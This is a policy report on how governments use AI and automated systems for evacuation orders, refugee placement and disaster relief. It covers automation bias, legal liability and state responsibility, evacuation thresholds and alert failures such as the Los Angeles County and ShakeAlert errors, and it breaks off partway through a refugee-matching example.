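# Government use of AI in evacuation, resettlement and disaster relief: oversight, human rights and liability

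## What governments automate and who can be held to account

Governments use software to help decide who must leave a dangerous place, where displaced people will live and who receives help after a disaster. Some of this software is artificial intelligence as the term is now usually used, meaning programs that learn patterns from past data. Much of it is simpler, such as a formula, a set of written rules or an alarm that sounds when a sensor reading passes a set level. These decisions affect people's lives, homes and incomes, sometimes within minutes. When one goes wrong, the people harmed may have a claim against the state or the company that built the software, and a prosecutor may charge an official. Nearly all the relevant law developed around human decisions, so how it applies to AI is often open to argument.

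An evacuation order is an official instruction to leave an area, not just to be ready to leave. In July 2026 the San Francisco company Ladris (2026) announced a system that recommends evacuation orders to incident commanders, who review and issue each one. In resettlement, a government assigns refugees to a region to live in or permanently moves residents off unsafe land. Switzerland's asylum authority has tested GeoMatch, which recommends a canton for each refugee household (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*). Relief is the money, goods or housing that a government gives people after a disaster or displacement. The UN's satellite centre has used AI to assess building damage from satellite images since late 2025, including in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, according to UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation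 lab. The charity GiveDirectly consulted a similar Google tool when it chose Jamaican communities for cash payments. The UN and GiveDirectly are not governments, but a relief ministry could use the same maps in the same way.

### What the software does

The oldest kind of program follows fixed rules. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) describes these as "if, then" instructions, which people can predict and explain but which cannot cover every possibility. They suit routine payments. Australia's welfare agency uses automation for some basic claims "that have predictable and repeatable outcomes", according to Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*. Fixed rules can also become outdated. In *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman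 reported that an Australian system that cancelled jobseekers' income support did not change when the law behind it did.

A prediction model, by contrast, uses past cases supplied by its developers to find patterns that link the facts of a case to its outcome. For a new case, it produces a number, such as the chance that a fire will reach a road by nightfall. Boutin notes that neither the developers nor the users of such a model can usually explain an individual result.

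An optimiser uses predictions like these to allocate something scarce. Suppose two families need homes, and two towns have one free home each. Family A has a 40% chance of finding work in the port town and 30% in the hill town. Family B has a 35% chance in the port town and 10% in the hill town. Sending A to the port town and B to the hill town gives an expected 0.5 families in work, while the reverse gives 0.65. An optimiser that maximises employment therefore sends family A to the hill town, where its own chance of finding work is lower. Even if the predictions are accurate, family A may object to the goal of maximising employment, which a government chose.

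Large language models, which can summarise reports, answer questions and draft messages, are the newest kind of tool. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, examines how these models might use live data and maps in emergency operations centres. It mostly proposes future work, prompted by emergency managers' complaints that agencies cannot see each other's information. Wildfire agencies have similar hopes for AI in general. A US official quoted in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) said it can help staff "separate noise from reality".

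### How much the machine does alone

Any of these programs can have more or less power. At the lowest level, usually called decision support, the program recommends an action and an official approves or rejects it. Ladris says its system does this, and GeoMatch worked this way in Switzerland.

An algorithm's recommendation is only advice if the official can evaluate and reject it. In a Swiss trial, placement officers followed 97% of recommendations, although about half were random draws within the quotas. This does not prove carelessness, since the officers may have had no better information, but the recommendation determined the placement in nearly every case. Boutin attributes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, to officials having the formal power to refuse a recommendation but no real capacity to evaluate it. In Utrecht University's *COA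 uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, two critics of a Dutch pilot of GeoMatch, researchers who analysed confidential agency documents, say that staff have no insight into the system's reasoning and that human oversight has therefore disappeared.

At the next degree, the system acts unless an official stops it. Boutin gives the military example of an air defence system in automatic mode, which fires at incoming threats while an operator has a short time to abort. A civilian equivalent would be an evacuation order that goes out after a ten-minute countdown unless the duty officer cancels it. An officer who is on another call in effect approves the order by doing nothing. Even though the officer could have cancelled it, if nobody considers the case before the countdown ends, the result is an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without an official considering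 the individual case.

Some systems act with no human check, usually because there is no time for one. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, tries to warn people a few seconds before strong shaking reaches them. On 4 December 2025 it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault, one had malfunctioned and one had picked up local noise. The processing centre identified the five signals as an earthquake, the software's safeguards failed to catch the mistake, and partner organisations passed the alert on to phones. Graff (2025) reported that people hundreds of miles away received instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy.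 This was a false alarm, although not an evacuation order. Nothing in USGS's explanation involves a learned model, and ordinary software can act without a human check just as AI can.

Researchers have begun to test whether AI could make larger disaster decisions. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (D'cruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that works through five stages, and at each one either decides or asks for more data. The paper reports 38.93% higher accuracy than human operators who had experience of disasters. But the prototype's decisions consist of classifying tweets and images by whether they are informative, what kind of humanitarian effort they concern and how severe the damage looks. Deciding whether to evacuate a town is much harder, because it also means weighing the harm of a needless evacuation against the harm of a late one.

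### The people behind a decision

In a hypothetical case, a river authority's software estimates the chance that a town will flood tonight and recommends an evacuation order if the estimate reaches a threshold of 40%. A threshold is the predicted risk at which a system recommends or triggers an action. The estimate reaches only 30%, nobody issues an order, and the river comes over the flood wall and kills several people. Lawyers trying to establish who is to blame for this missed alarm would find that several people had each done only part of the work.

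The data provider runs the river gauges, one of which may have frozen at a normal level, much as ShakeAlert received misleading data from seismometers. The forecaster turned the readings into a probability. The flood alone does not show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Showing an error would require checking many past forecasts or finding a flaw in the method. The supplier, meaning the company or institute that builds or runs the system, may have written code that interpreted readings from a failed gauge as a normal river level.

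Several officials also played a part. One set the threshold. If it had been 20%, the town would have received its order, but so would other towns on nights when nothing happened. Choosing between missed alarms and false alarms is a value judgement that tends to be hard for outsiders to see. Six days after the ShakeAlert error, lawmakers wrote to USGS to ask about its criteria for issuing alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Another official, on duty that night, either saw "30%, no action recommended" and approved it or never opened the screen. Above them, a minister bought the system, set the budget and decided how many people would staff the control room.

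A government agency that uses a tool may also help design it. In Switzerland, the asylum authority chose which facts about a refugee GeoMatch would use and what the tool would maximise, so a complaint about the design would fall on both the authority and the builders.

### Routes to a remedy

There are four legal routes for holding someone to account for a bad decision. They differ in who starts the case, what that person has to prove and what the court can do. The details vary by country.

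| Route | Who brings it, against whom | What they must prove | Standard of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claim | Injured people or their families, against the public body, the supplier or both | A legal duty, a breach of it, and loss that the breach caused | More likely than not in common law countries; the judge's firm conviction in Germany and some other civil law systems | Compensation |
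| Court review | A person whom a decision affects, against the authority that made it | That the decision was unlawful, for example because the authority lacked the power, used an unfair procedure or acted irrationally | Mostly legal argument over documents; the civil standard for disputed facts | The court cancels the decision or orders a new one; money is rare |
| Human rights complaint | Victims or close relatives, against the state, usually after trying the national courts | That the state breached a right, including a duty to protect it | At the European Court of Human Rights, beyond reasonable doubt, though strong inferences can be enough | A finding of violation, often compensation, and a duty to put things right |
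| Criminal prosecution | Usually a public prosecutor, against named individuals and in some countries companies | Every element of the offence, including intent or the required degree of negligence | Beyond reasonable doubt, or its local equivalent | Prison, a fine or a ban from office |

Civil claims and court review suit different cases. A widow whose husband drowned in the flood would have to show that the river authority owed him a duty and that an evacuation order would probably have saved him. Her claim may still fail on immunity, a rule that blocks a claim or prosecution against the state or its officials even if they were at fault. Court review offers her little, since a judge can only cancel a decision and her husband is already dead. It is more useful to a refugee sent to the wrong region, or a family refused a rebuilding grant by a computer, because the authority can still decide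 again. Even so, people who cannot learn the reasons for a decision will struggle to show that those reasons were unlawful, and the Utrecht researchers say that refugees in the Dutch pilot do not know why the agency chose their municipality.

In a human rights claim the defendant is the state as a whole, so the widow does not have to identify which link in the chain failed. She would rely on a positive obligation, a state's duty to take steps to protect people, not just to avoid harming them. The Strasbourg court's standard of proof sounds like that of a criminal trial, but the court applies it more flexibly and can draw inferences against a government that alone holds the records. This may matter a good deal in cases about software, because the agency or its supplier holds the logs.

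Criminal liability is the hardest to establish. The prosecutor must identify a particular person and a particular act or omission, prove a guilty state of mind or serious negligence, and link that person to the deaths. When the charge is a failure to act, many systems also require a guarantor position, meaning that the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm and can be punished for not acting as if they had caused it. Cases in which several people in a chain were each slightly careless are among the hardest to prosecute.

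Ombudsmen and public inquiries are separate from all four. In the Australian case, the Ombudsman made seven recommendations, including one on processes to ensure lawful decisions. Both agencies accepted them while cancellations were paused. An ombudsman generally cannot order anyone to pay, but can often obtain documents that a claimant would spend years trying to get.

### Whose act it is

Holding a state to account under human rights law requires a rule for deciding what counts as its conduct. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, is the main statement of the general rules. It is not a treaty, but courts treat much of it as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

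Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility covers any organ of the state, at national or local level, whatever its function. A city fire department's acts therefore count as acts of the state, just as a ministry's do. Article 5 adds bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company with statutory power to grant or refuse relief. Article 7 keeps the state responsible when an official exceeds instructions, and Article 8 covers private parties who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Merely selling a flood model does not make a firm part of the state, but officials' use of the model is state conduct.

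None of these articles mentions the tools an organ uses, and the case for applying them to AI comes largely from writing about weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that if a state organ fields the system, its conduct is the state's "irrespective of what executed the individual action". Boutin thinks this oversimplifies, because the law of state responsibility assumes human conduct, and an operator who only watches a machine may not have contributed any. Verfassungsblog (2024) also doubts that a state could simply designate an AI system as one of its organs, and traces responsibility through the people who deploy and use it.

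Boutin's solution is to look beyond the operator to earlier decisions. Where operators have real control, attribution rests on what they did. Where they have only a veto and no time to use it, attribution rests on the conduct of those who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. Where the system only advises, the answer depends on how much control the official really had over the outcome. If the official could not properly assess the advice, Boutin finds it stronger to rely on the conduct of those who chose to adopt and deploy the system. Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap" and adds that many of the arguments hold outside the military. In the flood case, a government could not escape responsibility by showing that the duty officer had no real control, since someone chose to run the control room that way.

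Diplomats have taken the same position on autonomous weapons. In 2022, states adopted a report affirming that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the same UN expert group, adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. D'cruz and colleagues argue that AI's unpredictability makes it unreasonable to hold operators or manufacturers fully accountable. Even if they are right, the state can still be responsible, because state responsibility, as Boutin points out, requires no proof of intent or fault. A court could therefore find the state responsible for the drownings even if every official were acquitted.

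For a state to be responsible, conduct attributed to it must also breach an international obligation. The false earthquake alert was an act of the United States because USGS is a federal agency, but a mistaken message to take cover probably breached no such obligation. When a breach occurs depends on the obligation. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A state can breach a duty to take precautions earlier, and Boutin argues on that basis that a state may be responsible for buying or building an unfit system before the system harms anyone.

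A government might plead force majeure, arguing that a flood was an irresistible or unforeseen event that made it materially impossible to meet its duty. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, that defence is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors. In any case, a flood does not make it impossible to send a warning. A national immunity rule can stop a widow's claim in her own country's courts, but under Article 32 a state may not rely on its internal law to avoid the consequences of a breach. It must end any continuing breach, which could mean switching off or repairing the software, and make full reparation for the injury.

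## How a forecast becomes an evacuation order

Before a town can receive an evacuation order, someone has to estimate where the fire or flood will go, when it will arrive and how long people need to get out. Someone also has to decide which streets to empty first and how likely the danger must be to justify an order. Officials then write the message, approve it and send it. Software now helps with each of these steps, though rarely with all of them in the same place. Each step relies on the previous one's output, so a wrong flood map can lead to an order for the wrong street, even if the order itself is well written.

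### Forecasting the hazard

The process starts with a warning sign, such as a gauge reading, a camera image or an emergency call, and here AI mostly saves time. According to Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026), a Gemini-based tool transcribed the first radio dispatch about a night-time fire in Washington state in July 2026 and flagged it in under 30 seconds. Volunteers at Watch Duty, a nonprofit alert app with no official role, then verified the fire and alerted their users. The tool's word error rate on poor-quality radio is still about 22%, down from 38%, so any street name it transcribes should be checked.

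Cameras can serve the same purpose. The Japanese company NEC has developed a model that scores footage from existing road and river cameras and notifies an operator when the score passes a set level, as Okawara reports in *深刻化する自然災害、防災を「AI」で進化させるNECの最新取り組み*. NEC's researchers consider it usable by day but not yet at night, and aim to put it into practical use in fiscal 2027.

A spread model uses the current position of the fire or water, the terrain and the weather forecast to map where the hazard will be at each hour. Physical simulations do this well but can be too slow to run during a flood. The developers of Japan's IDR4M (Integrated-system of Disaster Reduction for Municipalities) therefore trained faster models on simulation results, one for each place where a major river's levee might break, according to Mitani (2023), in *市町村災害対応統合システムの開発*. Each model estimates the flooded area from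 the river level. Mitani reports an accuracy of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, but these figures appear to measure agreement with the simulation, not with real floods. Errors in the simulation, such as a levee set half a metre too high, will carry over into the faster model's estimates.

Forecasters usually get a probability by running a model many times with slightly different starting conditions. If water reaches the town in 3 runs out of 100, the forecast is 3%. There may be too few past forecasts of rare disasters to check whether these probabilities are reliable. Forecasting tools can also fail during a disaster. A new Japanese tool for predicting bands of intense rain malfunctioned during Typhoon Jangmi in June 2026, and officials in the town of Nachikatsuura got the information directly from the Meteorological Agency instead, according to News On Japan's *Local Residents Struggle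 to Respond as New Disaster Warning* (2026).

### Clearing the roads

Planners also need to know the clearance time, which is how long it takes everyone to get out. It depends on the number of people, the number of cars and the capacity of the exits. Suppose that 6,000 people travel three to a car, and that the only road out carries 1,000 cars an hour. The 2,000 cars take two hours to leave, plus the time people need to read the message, pack and collect their pets. If people travel two to a car, the cars take three hours to leave.

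A 2025 study estimated that evacuating more than 20,000 residents from the hills of Berkeley, California, could take up to four hours, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Faster, fiercer wildfires are testing evacuation plans*. Rescuing older and infirm residents would take 262 buses, 48 wheelchair-accessible vans and 66 ambulances, all entering streets that other residents would be trying to leave. In Santa Barbara County, researchers have mapped the number of people per exit lane in each neighbourhood to find the bottlenecks. IDR4M estimates travel times to shelters with a model that its developers trained on driving records and Google Maps predictions, then adjusts the times for the people making the trip.

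These estimates go wrong when a crash or the fire itself closes a road, or when families take more cars than planners assumed. They also determine how long the official can wait for a better forecast. A fire eight hours away might have a 2% chance of reaching the town, and a fire one hour away a 60% chance. If evacuation takes four hours, the official can't wait for the 60% forecast and has to decide at least four hours ahead, when the probability is still low and uncertain. One mayor who took part in the IDR4M trials recalled having only an hour to act during a typhoon two years earlier, which left older residents too little time to leave comfortably.

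### Dividing the map into zones

Officials divide the map into named zones because it is impractical to issue an evacuation order for an exact flood outline. Los Angeles County uses Genasys EVAC, part of the Genasys Protect software. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) explained that it bought the system after the 2018 Woolsey Fire. Firefighters in the field can name a zone over the radio, and staff in the alert centre can target the same zone in Genasys ALERT, the companion program that sends messages. Previously, staff drew the area on a map by hand and moved files between several systems, which the county describes as subjective, slow and prone to error.

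Evacuation zones that are too large put needless cars on the road, while zones that are too small leave out people in danger. One Japanese mayor told IDR4M's developers that the city had been issuing orders for its entire flood zone at once. Regional maps also often show blank spots where neighbouring agencies' systems cannot share data, so Ladris, the company behind the evacuation software described above, released a free zone format in February 2026. Ladris also tries to avoid boundaries that run through homes. Even with a shared map, neighbouring agencies may issue different instructions. In 2016, Grist reports, two adjacent California counties responded to the same wildfire differently, one with a "voluntary evacuation" and the other with a "mandatory evacuation".

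### How likely is likely enough?

Meteorologists have a rule, called the cost-loss rule, for deciding when to act on an uncertain forecast. Let C be the expected number of deaths from moving everyone, whether or not the hazard strikes, and let L be the expected number if everyone stays and it does strike. If the probability of a strike is p, the expected number of deaths from staying is p × L. Evacuating therefore leads to fewer expected deaths when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L.

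The invented figures below apply the rule to a town and a care home in it, both facing the same 5% chance of a flood.

| | Town | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from moving everyone (C) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Expected deaths if they stay and the flood comes (L) | 50 | 30 |
| Threshold (C/L) | 1% | 10% |
| Expected deaths from staying, at a 5% chance of flood | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected deaths from leaving | 0.5 | 3 |

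Under the rule, the official should evacuate the town but not the care home, even though a flood would reach both. The town's threshold is so low that 99 out of 100 orders given at exactly a 1% chance of flooding would be false alarms, and the official would still have been right to give them.

The same rule can be used to check a threshold that has already been chosen. In the earlier flood example, the river authority's software recommended an order only once the probability reached 40%. On lives alone, that threshold makes sense only if moving the town would kill two people for every five the flood would kill. That is hard to believe for most towns, and a lawyer for the bereaved families could question whoever chose the threshold about this calculation.

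The rule rests on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **Everyone leaves, and leaving fully protects them.** If an order prevents only half of the deaths, the town's threshold doubles to 2%. An order that comes too late can even put people in more danger. At Level 5 of Japan's warning scale, residents should protect themselves where they are because evacuating may be dangerous, according to *Five-Level System Simplifies Disaster Information Sharing in Japan*.
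- **The probability is accurate.** If the town's "1%" floods really happen once in 300 times, orders at that threshold will kill more people than they save.
- **The choice is now or never.** An official who can wait an hour for a better forecast, and still clear the roads, may do better by waiting.
- **Only deaths matter, and all deaths count equally.** The rule ignores injuries, lost wages and empty homes. It also treats a death on an evacuation bus, which the order caused, as equal to a drowning at home, which an order might have prevented. Many people would not treat them as equal.

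Better data can improve the estimates of p, C and L, but it cannot settle that last point. One research system, Climate RADAR, sets its thresholds so that missed alarms count for more than false alarms (Lim, 2026, *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*), but somebody still has to decide how much more. Municipal staff in the system's pilot asked who would be responsible if a recommendation were wrong, and the developers responded by logging the time, model version and data sources behind each one. Such a log helps show how a system reached its result, but it does not justify the threshold. A named person with the authority to make that value judgement should be accountable for it. Otherwise, a supplier's engineer may end up setting the threshold arbitrarily.

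### Deaths from evacuation

The care home in the example has a high threshold because moving frail people is dangerous. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Nomura, Gilmour, Tsubokura and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed 715 residents of five homes in Minamisoma. Residents died at 2.7 times the pre-disaster rate, though the earthquake and the shortages that followed may account for some of the increase. The ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 across the homes, which suggests that how a home handled the crisis mattered a great deal.

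*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (Murakami, Ono, Tsubokura and colleagues, 2015) estimates that residents of three nursing homes lost about 11,000 days of life expectancy in total because of the rapid evacuation. If they had stayed and received a high dose of 100 millisieverts, residents and staff would have lost about 5,800 days. If those estimates are right, the evacuation did more harm than the radiation would have, and no probability of exposure at that level would have justified the rush. The people who ordered the evacuation did not know what the doses would be, so the estimates are more useful for planning future evacuations than for judging their decision.

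In *To Evacuate or Shelter in Place*, Dosa, Hyer and colleagues (2012) studied a larger sample of 36,389 American nursing home residents exposed to four Gulf Coast hurricanes. They estimated that evacuating raised a resident's chance of dying within 90 days by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the storm. In a home with 100 residents, that means roughly three to five extra deaths, so the table's figure of 3 is at the low end.

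Healthier people also die on the road. Before Hurricane Rita reached Texas in September 2005, more than two million people left the Houston area and the coast, and many sat in traffic for hours in extreme heat. *Evacuation Planning in Texas* (2006), by the research office of the Texas House of Representatives, reports that the state linked 139 deaths to the storm, including 73 that occurred before it arrived. Twenty-three of the dead were nursing home evacuees whose bus caught fire near Dallas, and ten others died of heat. A planner who sets C at zero because leaving seems safe would ignore these evacuation deaths.

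### False alarms and the next order

Some officials worry that people who evacuate unnecessarily will stay at home next time. The evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the same summer and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether they left again. Neither result necessarily applies to wildfires or floods. People can lose several days' pay in an evacuation, far more than they lose by sheltering in a basement for a few minutes during a tornado warning.

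People can tire of repeated alerts even when the danger is real. A few weeks after a 2017 wildfire, Santa Barbara County sent alerts to residents of Montecito before a rainstorm that set off a mudslide, according to Grist. Many residents thought leaving was optional, and others did not want to leave twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people. The wording made matters worse because the county told people in its "voluntary" zone to be ready to leave when most of them should already have left.

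The cost-loss rule can take account of this. If each false alarm adds an expected F deaths in later disasters, because some people ignore the next order, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(L + F). With F at 0.5, as large as the evacuation's own death toll, the town's threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. That is still very low, which is an argument for ordering early and explaining false alarms honestly. Nachikatsuura's mayor, Junichiro Hori, reasoned similarly during Typhoon Jangmi. The town advised older residents to leave before the Meteorological Agency issued the matching warning, and Hori accepted that this might be a false alarm. The town reported no major damage, although a resident who stayed behind needed firefighters' help to get past floodwater.

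But an official's own incentives can favour waiting. ProPublica quotes Steven Kuhr, a former head of emergency management for New York state, on officials' reluctance to send alerts. Some of his counterparts lost their jobs after sounding an alarm for a disaster that fizzled. An official who expects to be fired for a false alarm, but only to share the blame for a missed disaster, will wait for a probability far above C/L before acting. In July 2025, officials in Kerr County, Texas, sent no alert through the federal alert system as a flash flood headed towards summer camps where hundreds of children were asleep.

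### Systems that recommend the order

Governments have gone as far as asking software to recommend evacuation orders, and two systems illustrate this. Ladris's Prime program takes in live incident data and continuously calculates a sequence of evacuation orders, so it recommends which zone should go first as well as whether to go. Ladris calls Prime "autonomous", presumably because it calculates without prompting, but it cannot contact crews in the field and a commander still issues every order.

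Ladris is running Prime with a small group of government partners. It plans a wider release for the 2027 fire season and expects to keep calibrating the program until then. The company's announcement contains no accuracy figures and no explanation of what threshold Prime uses or who sets it. If the recommendation keeps changing, a commander may approve a sequence that the program has already revised.

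IDR4M leaves the evacuation decision to the mayor. It multiplies the strength of the hazard by the vulnerability of the area, which is based on factors such as the number of older residents and their distance from shelters. It then gives each school district a colour that corresponds to one of Japan's evacuation levels, with forecasts up to 12 hours ahead that are updated every ten minutes. At Level 3, older people and others who need more time should leave, and Level 4 is an evacuation order for everyone in the area. A national Level 4 flood warning is only a guideline for the local authority, according to News On Japan's *Level 4 Flood Danger Warning Issued for Rivers in Southern Japan* (2026).

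IDR4M's developers used machine learning to train the program behind its recommendations on simulated disasters, then adjusted it to match local judgement. In workshops, disaster staff replayed past floods and decided when they would have issued orders, while the developers recorded what each person looked at and why. In the city of Kakogawa, this process led the developers to change how they scored older residents. Adjusting the program this way could also make it too cautious about false alarms, because the officials' own thresholds for issuing orders may be too high.

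Eighteen municipalities tested IDR4M between 2018 and 2022. At 9:10 a.m. on 8 August 2021, the system indicated that the risk in the city of Katori would reach Level 3 at about 1:10 p.m. The official heavy-rain warning came at 1:36 p.m., and the city advised older residents to leave at 2:50 p.m. The system gave staff about four extra hours to prepare. However, this example comes from the developers, and a single case does not show how often the system's risk levels were wrong.

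The system has since spread, and a 2025 plan from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, *IDR4Mの全国展開の加速化プロジェクト*, aims to speed up its introduction across the country. Mitani's *Development of an Evacuation Decision Support System* describes continuing work under a Cabinet Office research programme, including a way for towns to feed the risk data into the disaster software they already own. The city of Ogori began a pilot of Mitani's AI system in 2025, according to News On Japan's *Using AI To Achieve Zero Evacuation Delays In Disasters*. The city's *避難情報等の発令・伝達マニュアル* (2026) also sets written criteria for issuing evacuation information for each river. If the colour on the screen and the written criteria conflict, the mayor will have to choose between them, and either choice may look negligent afterwards. In 2023 the developers were still seeking official recognition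 of IDR4M's advice under Japan's flood control law.

### Writing the message

After an official decides to evacuate an area, someone has to write a short alert. A US phone alert allows at most 90 or 360 characters and no pictures, so Los Angeles County adds a link to a web page with a map. The text should state the sender, the danger, the place, who must act and what they should do. Officials who write one alert in a decade often leave some of this out.

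Language models are good at this kind of editing. Grist describes a New Mexico county's flood alert that told people to evacuate without naming the sender or the area. Software from the startup EM1 rewrote it in seconds, adding the county's name and a warning not to walk or drive through floodwater. But the new version had blanks for the location of the flood and the area to evacuate. The model could not supply these facts, which an order needs most. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, and none yet lets it automate extreme-weather alerts. Most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, though experts told Grist that many employees use personal or free chatbot accounts anyway. An agency that does not know about this use has no record of it, which would make errors harder to trace later.

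One such error became public in October 2026. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect graphic, made by a chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Grist that the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk to the county and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". An official used the graphic to persuade people of a danger, though it was not an evacuation order. A polished map can make an invented forecast look like one based on measurements, and an official without meteorological training may be unable to tell the difference.

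### Approving and sending it

In Los Angeles County, the commander in the field decides which zones need to evacuate and radios the request through dispatchers to a watch centre staffed around the clock. When the county opens its emergency operations centre, a representative at the command post relays the request to the alert unit there. Each handover takes time and can introduce a mistake. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that an outside review of the January 2025 fires, including the Eaton fire, found that a lack of resources and outdated alert policies had delayed evacuation warnings. In Valencia, Spain, in October 2024, the phone alert came after floodwater had killed many of the victims. Faster forecasting alone would not have fixed either delay, because people still had to act on what they knew.

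The alert system can also fail after everyone has done their part. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County staff sent an evacuation message about the Kenneth Fire that was meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills but went to nearly 10 million people. The county's explanation that day, *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), called the message an "evacuation order" in one sentence and a "warning" in the next, which left unclear whether residents had to leave.

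According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the area that staff had selected for the Kenneth Fire alert never reached the federal alert system. Genasys, whose software they were using, blamed a probable network disruption. With no area attached, the alert went to the whole county, and the software did not warn staff that this would happen. They cancelled it in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. The county at first suspected that phone masts were resending stored messages as their power returned, but Garcia's inquiry pointed to overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers.

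A person had approved the Kenneth Fire alert correctly, but a different message went out. Human approval cannot catch an error that happens after it, so the software has to show the sender the final alert area and must not fill one in when it is missing. Genasys has since added a warning that appears before a countywide alert. Blocking countywide alerts completely might be worse, since in a fast fire an alert that covers too large an area may be better than none.

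Nobody has established exactly what went wrong. The county says Genasys traced the fault to a new version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. Genasys's chief executive, Richard Danforth, told the Los Angeles Times, "Is it our software? I don't know" (*Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*, 2025). Genasys later blamed fast-changing conditions and overlapping systems, and complained that the inquiry had ignored how much its software speeds up alerts. Garcia's report suggested that the county's independent fire review might examine the company's explanation further. The review left out the alert. When KNX News asked why, the county replied that Garcia's report had already dealt with it (*L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*).

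## How algorithms decide where refugees are sent

Many countries choose where newly arrived refugees will live, usually through quotas based on each region's population. Officials rarely consider whether a particular person is likely to find work there. German authorities consider family ties but nothing else about the individual, according to Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues in *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration?*, and refugees must then stay where they are placed for three years. Most refugees have no home in the country to lose, unlike residents whom a government moves permanently off unsafe land, so disputes about placement tend to concern their prospects.

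The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch, a tool that the Swiss and Dutch asylum agencies have tested. The lab designed it to raise refugee employment without changing how many refugees each region takes.

### From past records to a suggested region

GeoMatch starts from an agency's records of earlier refugees, which show where each person went and whether they found work. The Swiss version used only a few facts about each person, such as age, gender, nationality and native language. It had no data on education or past jobs because the Swiss register does not record them, according to Bansak and colleagues' report on the Swiss trial. The Dutch version includes both education and past jobs.

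The developers then train a separate model for each of Switzerland's 26 cantons and each of the Netherlands' 35 labour market regions. Each model is a long series of small decision trees, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. When a refugee arrives, each model for that country estimates the person's chance of working in its region, based on similar people who went there before. The models contain no data on current vacancies, so jobs at a factory that opened last month do not affect the estimates.

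Families move together, so the program has to combine its estimates for the members into one family score. The Swiss authority asked for the average across the adults. The Dutch version estimates the chance that at least one member finds a job. The two rules can send the same family to different places, as with this invented couple, whose chances are assumed to be independent:

| | Husband | Wife | Average | At least one in work |
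|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45% | 5% | 25% | 48% |
| South | 30% | 22% | 26% | 45% |

The Swiss rule favours the south, where both spouses have a reasonable chance of finding work, while the Dutch rule favours the north, where the wife will almost certainly be out of work. The choice between the rules is partly a judgement about how much a second job in the family is worth.

Next, the program assigns families to regions under the quotas. Zurich takes 17.9% of Swiss asylum cases and Appenzell Innerrhoden 0.2%, and officials must also spread the main nationalities in those proportions. Because families arrive one at a time, the program simulates future arrivals based on past ones and holds back scarce places for later families who are likely to need them more. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Utrecht criticism mentioned earlier, describes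 how the Dutch version scores each family in each region by combining the family's job prospects there, the effect on future refugees' chances, and how full the region already is.

The Swiss program suggested a single canton, while the Dutch one suggests three regions. Dutch staff see the suggestions after interviewing the refugee and may add as many as three of their own. A separate decision-maker then picks one region from the list.

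### The family that loses ten points

An optimiser may send a family to a place where it is less likely to find work, as the earlier example of the port town and the hill town showed. Suppose the north and the south each have one place left. Family A has a predicted 50% chance of finding work in the north and 40% in the south. Family B has a predicted 45% chance in the north and 20% in the south. Sending A north and B south gives an expected 0.70 families in work. Swapping them raises this to 0.85, as A's chance falls by 10 points and B's rises by 25.

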